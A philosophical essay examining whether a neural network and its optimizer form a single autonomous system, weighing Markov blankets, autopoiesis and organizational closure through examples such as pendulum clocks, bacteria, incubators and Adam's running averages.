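A Markov blanket is about statistical dependence. Kirchhoff and colleagues give the example of two pendulum clocks hanging from a movable beam. Each clock shakes the beam, which shakes the other clock, and the two fall into step. In their account, the beam is a Markov blanket because once we know how it is moving, we learn nothing more about one clock by observing the other. But the clocks don't make the beam or repair each other, so the system has a Markov blanket without autopoiesis or organizational closure.

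A Markov blanket can also fail while the system inside it keeps going. An X-ray can pass through a bacterium's membrane and damage its DNA. The state of the membrane doesn't reveal this damage, so the membrane isn't a perfect blanket, but the bacterium may repair its DNA and go on producing itself. Similarly, a cosmic ray can flip a bit in a stored weight without affecting the input or the gradient. The blanket around the network has then failed, but the weights and Adam's averages still depend on each other as before.

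Autopoiesis and closure can come apart because parts can maintain one another without making one another, as the weights and Adam's averages might.

The tests agree about a bacterium because its membrane does several jobs. It controls much of what gets in, it is a product of the metabolism, and the metabolism can't work without it. In a computer, different parts do these jobs. The data supply determines what reaches the network, the operating system protects the memory, and the update rule produces the new weights, so we should expect the tests to disagree.

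### Does a blanket amount to closure?

Kirchhoff and colleagues nevertheless treat blankets and closure as versions of one idea. They say that Markov blankets formulate operational closure (another name for organizational closure) statistically, and that "any Markov blanketed system will embody recurrent processes of autopoietic self-generation". The second claim can't be right as it stands, because the pendulums they use as an example have a Markov blanket but don't generate themselves.

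They partly deal with this by distinguishing two kinds of active inference. The pendulums engage in "mere" active inference, which only means that the motion of each carries information about the other. Autonomous systems engage in "adaptive" active inference, which requires a model of what would happen if they acted differently. For example, an animal that can't swim has to keep away from a riverbank without first falling in to learn that it's dangerous.

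By this standard, a network and its optimizer are closer to the pendulums. The optimizer usually takes one step based on the current slope and the momentum left over from earlier steps, without comparing it with any other step. Some optimizers try several step sizes and keep the one that gives the lowest loss, but they compare the results of only a single update.

Kirchhoff and colleagues also give a more formal reason for calling the pendulums non-autonomous. They consider the pendulums a Markov chain, in which the past makes no difference once we know the present state. Candidate B has this property too, but only because we included the momentum among its variables. A bacterium and its surroundings would presumably also have it if our description included every molecule, so we can't use this property to tell which systems are autonomous.

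Enactivists object that free-energy theorists assume a blanket, whereas a living system has to produce whatever separates it from its surroundings. A crystal can last a long time, but it doesn't keep remaking the processes that formed it, so lasting isn't enough for autopoiesis. A cell separates itself from its surroundings inside as well as at its edge. Many bacteria, for example, have an immune system called CRISPR that cuts up viral DNA after it gets in. The objection seems right, and it applies directly to B, whose blanket consists of inputs and targets that B didn't make.

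Enactivists also object to the assumption of a steady state. When a person learns a skill or recovers from an illness, the change can affect which variables matter and how they influence one another, while in a steady state all the probabilities stay fixed. This objection is weaker for a network, because ordinary training changes the weights a great deal but leaves the list of weights and the update rule the same. If engineers lower the step size in stages, we could describe the run as a series of steady states, provided each stage lasts long enough to reach one. Enactivists point out that a similar description of an organism would leave the transitions between its steady states unexplained. In training, the engineers' schedule causes these transitions, though the schedule is outside B.

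From the free-energy side, Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2019) argue in *A tale of two densities* that active inference is enactive inference, and that people have misrepresented its generative models by confusing it with related Bayesian theories. Kirchhoff and colleagues similarly argue that a fish's body is a model of the water because it fits how water behaves, though the fish needn't represent the water internally. This addresses one enactivist objection, since enactivists reject the idea that minds work by building internal pictures of the world. It doesn't answer the objection about production, because the fish's fit with the water doesn't explain what produces the fish.

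Clark's *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* has a better answer to the objection about history. A caterpillar's Markov blanket doesn't survive the change into a butterfly, so Clark suggests that the whole life cycle is the system that persists. Enactivists can reply that genes determine this sequence in advance, but not whether someone learns to drive. Clark thinks evolution has also prepared us to learn, even if it hasn't prepared us for driving in particular. That may be true, but it makes the steady state of a human life so general that we could hardly check whether anyone was in it.

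The enactivists have the better argument on the narrower question of whether a Markov blanket shows that a system is closed. The pendulums have a blanket but are not closed, so having a blanket does not establish closure.

### When something necessary is still outside

Even if a network depends completely on its optimizer, because its weights would stay random without it, the optimizer needn't be part of the same system. A bacterium needs sugar and a premature infant may need an incubator, but neither the sugar in the water nor the incubator is part of the organism that depends on it.

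Montévil and Mossio's definition of closure already requires the dependence to run both ways, and Kirchhoff and colleagues quote the enactivist Ezequiel Di Paolo making a similar point. The bacterium depends on sugar but does nothing to maintain the supply.

Feedback alone doesn't make the dependence mutual. Many incubators measure the infant's skin temperature and adjust the heater, so the infant and the heater keep affecting each other, as a network and its optimizer do. But the infant doesn't help keep the heater in working order, since the heater still works after a nurse takes the infant out.

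The water boatman, an insect that breathes underwater from air bubbles it traps with tiny hairs on its abdomen, is a harder case. As it uses up the oxygen, more enters the bubbles from the water. Kirchhoff and colleagues count the bubbles as part of the insect's Markov blanket because it couldn't minimize free energy without them. The same reasoning would make the incubator part of the infant. A better reason to count the bubbles is that they also depend on the insect, which holds them in place and draws in new oxygen by breathing.

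Adam's running averages are a little like the bubbles. If the gradients fell to zero while the program kept running, both averages would decay to zero. But the likeness is limited, because an average of zero still works, and Adam starts every run with both averages at zero. The update rule is more like the incubator's heater, since the network affects what it does at each step but doesn't keep it working.

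Loose wording can hide the difference between needing something and containing it. The blog post *di paolo on extended mind 1* (2010) criticizes Di Paolo for describing the extended mind thesis as the claim that our cognitive skills "rely crucially on" technology outside the body. This phrase could mean that the technology affects our thinking or that it is part of our thinking, and the thesis requires the second meaning. Saying that a network relies crucially on its optimizer likewise leaves open whether the optimizer affects the network or is part of it.

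Clark accepts that Markov blankets don't help here. He describes an experiment in which stiffening people's faces with Botox made them read emotional sentences more slowly. Moving the face might be part of understanding a sentence, or it might just provide extra input. We would have to know which before we could say whether the face is inside the mind's blanket.

The optimizer might count as a part if it and the network together formed an autonomous system. *Making Sense of Sense Making* (2012) requires the processes of an autonomous system to meet Varela's two requirements for closure, mutual dependence and unity, and also to determine how the system can interact with the world. The unity needn't be in physical space. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) note that Varela extended the idea to other domains, so we can't rule out a system of numbers from the start.

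Ordinary training lacks the mutual dependence, because the network doesn't help generate or maintain the update rule. This would change if the constants in the momentum rule, 0.9 and 0.1, drifted at random with every tick of the computer's clock and signals from the network kept correcting them. The drift would have to continue even when no updates were running, unlike weight decay, which happens only during updates. If we then replaced the trained weights with random ones, nothing would correct the constants, and the optimizer would eventually stop working. That dependence would give us a good reason to call the optimizer part of the system.

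Anyone can replace a network's weights with random ones in an ordinary training program. The optimizer will still work and will start training the random weights.

### Can the boundary depend on our purpose?

Clark would probably say that there is no fact about whether the network and its optimizer are one system. He describes living things as layers of Markov blankets within Markov blankets, and holds that "no blanket or set of blankets is privileged in and of itself". A liver cell has one boundary and the liver has another, and which we need depends on what we want to explain. By the same reasoning, the network would have one boundary, the network plus its optimizer would have another, and neither would be the real one.

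Clark also argues against excluding things because they are inert. He imagines aliens whose brains store exact images in something like flash memory. The images do nothing until an alien retrieves one, but we would still count them as part of its memory. He therefore sees no good reason to exclude a notebook that does the same job for a person. By the same argument, we shouldn't exclude saved momentum values just because they do nothing between updates. But plenty of inert things aren't part of anyone's memory, so the argument answers an objection to including the momentum values without giving us a reason to include them.

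Clark's pluralism works well for practical questions. An engineer needs different parts to deploy a model than to resume a training run, and may also have to look at the data and the loss function to find out why the network learned a mistake. Once we know the purpose, there is a right answer about which parts to include.

Pluralism gives us a reason to stop asking whether the error signal is the network's own standard, but a boundary we choose for our own purposes can't answer that question. A bacterium still needs sugar when a biologist decides to study its membrane in isolation. If the error counted as the network's own only because we found it useful to include the optimizer inside the boundary, the standard would still be ours.

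Some free-energy theorists hold a version of pluralism that doesn't rely on anyone's purposes. *Extended predictive minds* quotes a 2019 passage in which Ramstead and others say they are letting biological systems "carve out their own boundaries". On this view, a system could have many boundaries and produce all of them itself. This would answer the question if it applied to training, but engineers wrote the program that produces the boundaries around A and B.

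Another part of Clark's view fits training better. He identifies an agent with a process that keeps rebuilding its boundaries, so the boundary can be in different places at different times. We could then say that the optimizer is part of the system during training but not in deployment, just as a caterpillar's jaws are part of the caterpillar but not of the butterfly. This avoids having to choose one boundary for the network's whole history. But the caterpillar's own cells carry out its transformation, while an engineer, or a limit that an engineer set, usually ends a training run.

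### What "one system" would imply about the error

Even if a network and its optimizer are one system, that system may not care about its errors. Saying that it cares combines three claims: the system computes the error, it represents the error, and the error matters to it. Evidence for one of these isn't necessarily evidence for the others.

The boundary is most relevant to the first claim. If the program has a step that computes wx − y, and the boundary includes that step, then the system computes the error. But a program can learn without such a step. In the one-weight network, x² = 1, so an update without momentum is

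w − 0.1(w − xy) = 0.9w + 0.1xy

A program that uses the right-hand side multiplies the input by the target and takes a running average of the results. Starting from a weight of 0, with x = 1 and y = 2, both versions give 0.2 and then 0.38. The error shrinks equally fast in both, but the program that uses the right-hand side never has to calculate it. Including the optimizer in the system therefore doesn't guarantee that the system computes the error, even if the network learns from its mistakes.

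Representation raises a similar problem. Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, points out that some learning methods reduce prediction error without explicitly representing it, because the error shrinks as the signals between parts of a network settle. Clark makes the related point that a single-celled organism could find food by reacting to chemicals, without predicting anything.

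A program that computes wx − y stores the result briefly and uses it to change the weight. This is enough for representation if a number represents whatever it reliably tracks and helps to control. More demanding theories also require that the system can make mistakes by a standard of its own, which again raises the question of whether it has one. In either case, we find out what the number does by reading the program. The number would do the same thing if the network and optimizer were two systems, with one representing the other's error. A verdict of "one system" therefore affects the second claim only by settling which system the representation belongs to.

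People usually mean the third claim when they ask whether a network has its own standard. Kiefer argues that the value of a cost function (another name for the loss) "has no intrinsic valence", meaning it isn't good or bad in itself. Its effect depends on the rest of the program. For example, if we change one sign in the update rule, the weight goes from 0 to −0.2 and then −0.42, further from 2 each time, because the same gradient now makes the error grow. The parts are still connected in the same way, and nothing in the program is worse off.

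Kiefer doesn't think moving the boundary would help. In his view, the trouble is that a digital computer suppresses the random fluctuations of its hardware, while in a living thing such fluctuations help drive what it wants and does. He compares digital information to a sign made of flaming letters, where the fire would burn just as well in any other shape. If he is right, an error can't matter to any ordinary digital system, with or without its optimizer. But his standard also makes fire a minimal form of life, because fire spreads by itself. That is hard to accept, and he has no experiment showing why fluctuations in the hardware should make the difference.

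The enactivist explanation is closer to the boundary tests. According to Wheeler, an autonomous system sets a norm of survival by maintaining itself, and events become significant to it because it either survives them or falls apart. So if a network and its optimizer were one system because they kept each other going, the verdict would support part of the third claim, since whatever threatened to break the system up would matter to it. A verdict based only on a Markov blanket wouldn't support even this, because a pair of pendulums can have a Markov blanket although nothing matters to them.

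Wheeler considers survival alone an impoverished norm, because a system either survives or doesn't. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, adaptivity, teleology, agency*, adds adaptivity, an organism's ability to regulate itself with respect to the conditions it needs to stay alive. A bacterium that turns back toward sugar before it starves is doing better than one that merely hasn't died yet. For training error to matter in this sense, a rise in error would have to threaten the system's existence, and the system would have to respond before it was too late.

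Engineers could create something similar with a script that deletes any run whose loss goes above 10, and an optimizer that lowers its step size as the loss approaches 10. The run would then need a low loss to survive, and it would adjust in time to avoid deletion. But without the script, a loss of 11 would not harm the run, whereas a bacterium without sugar starves because of its own chemistry.
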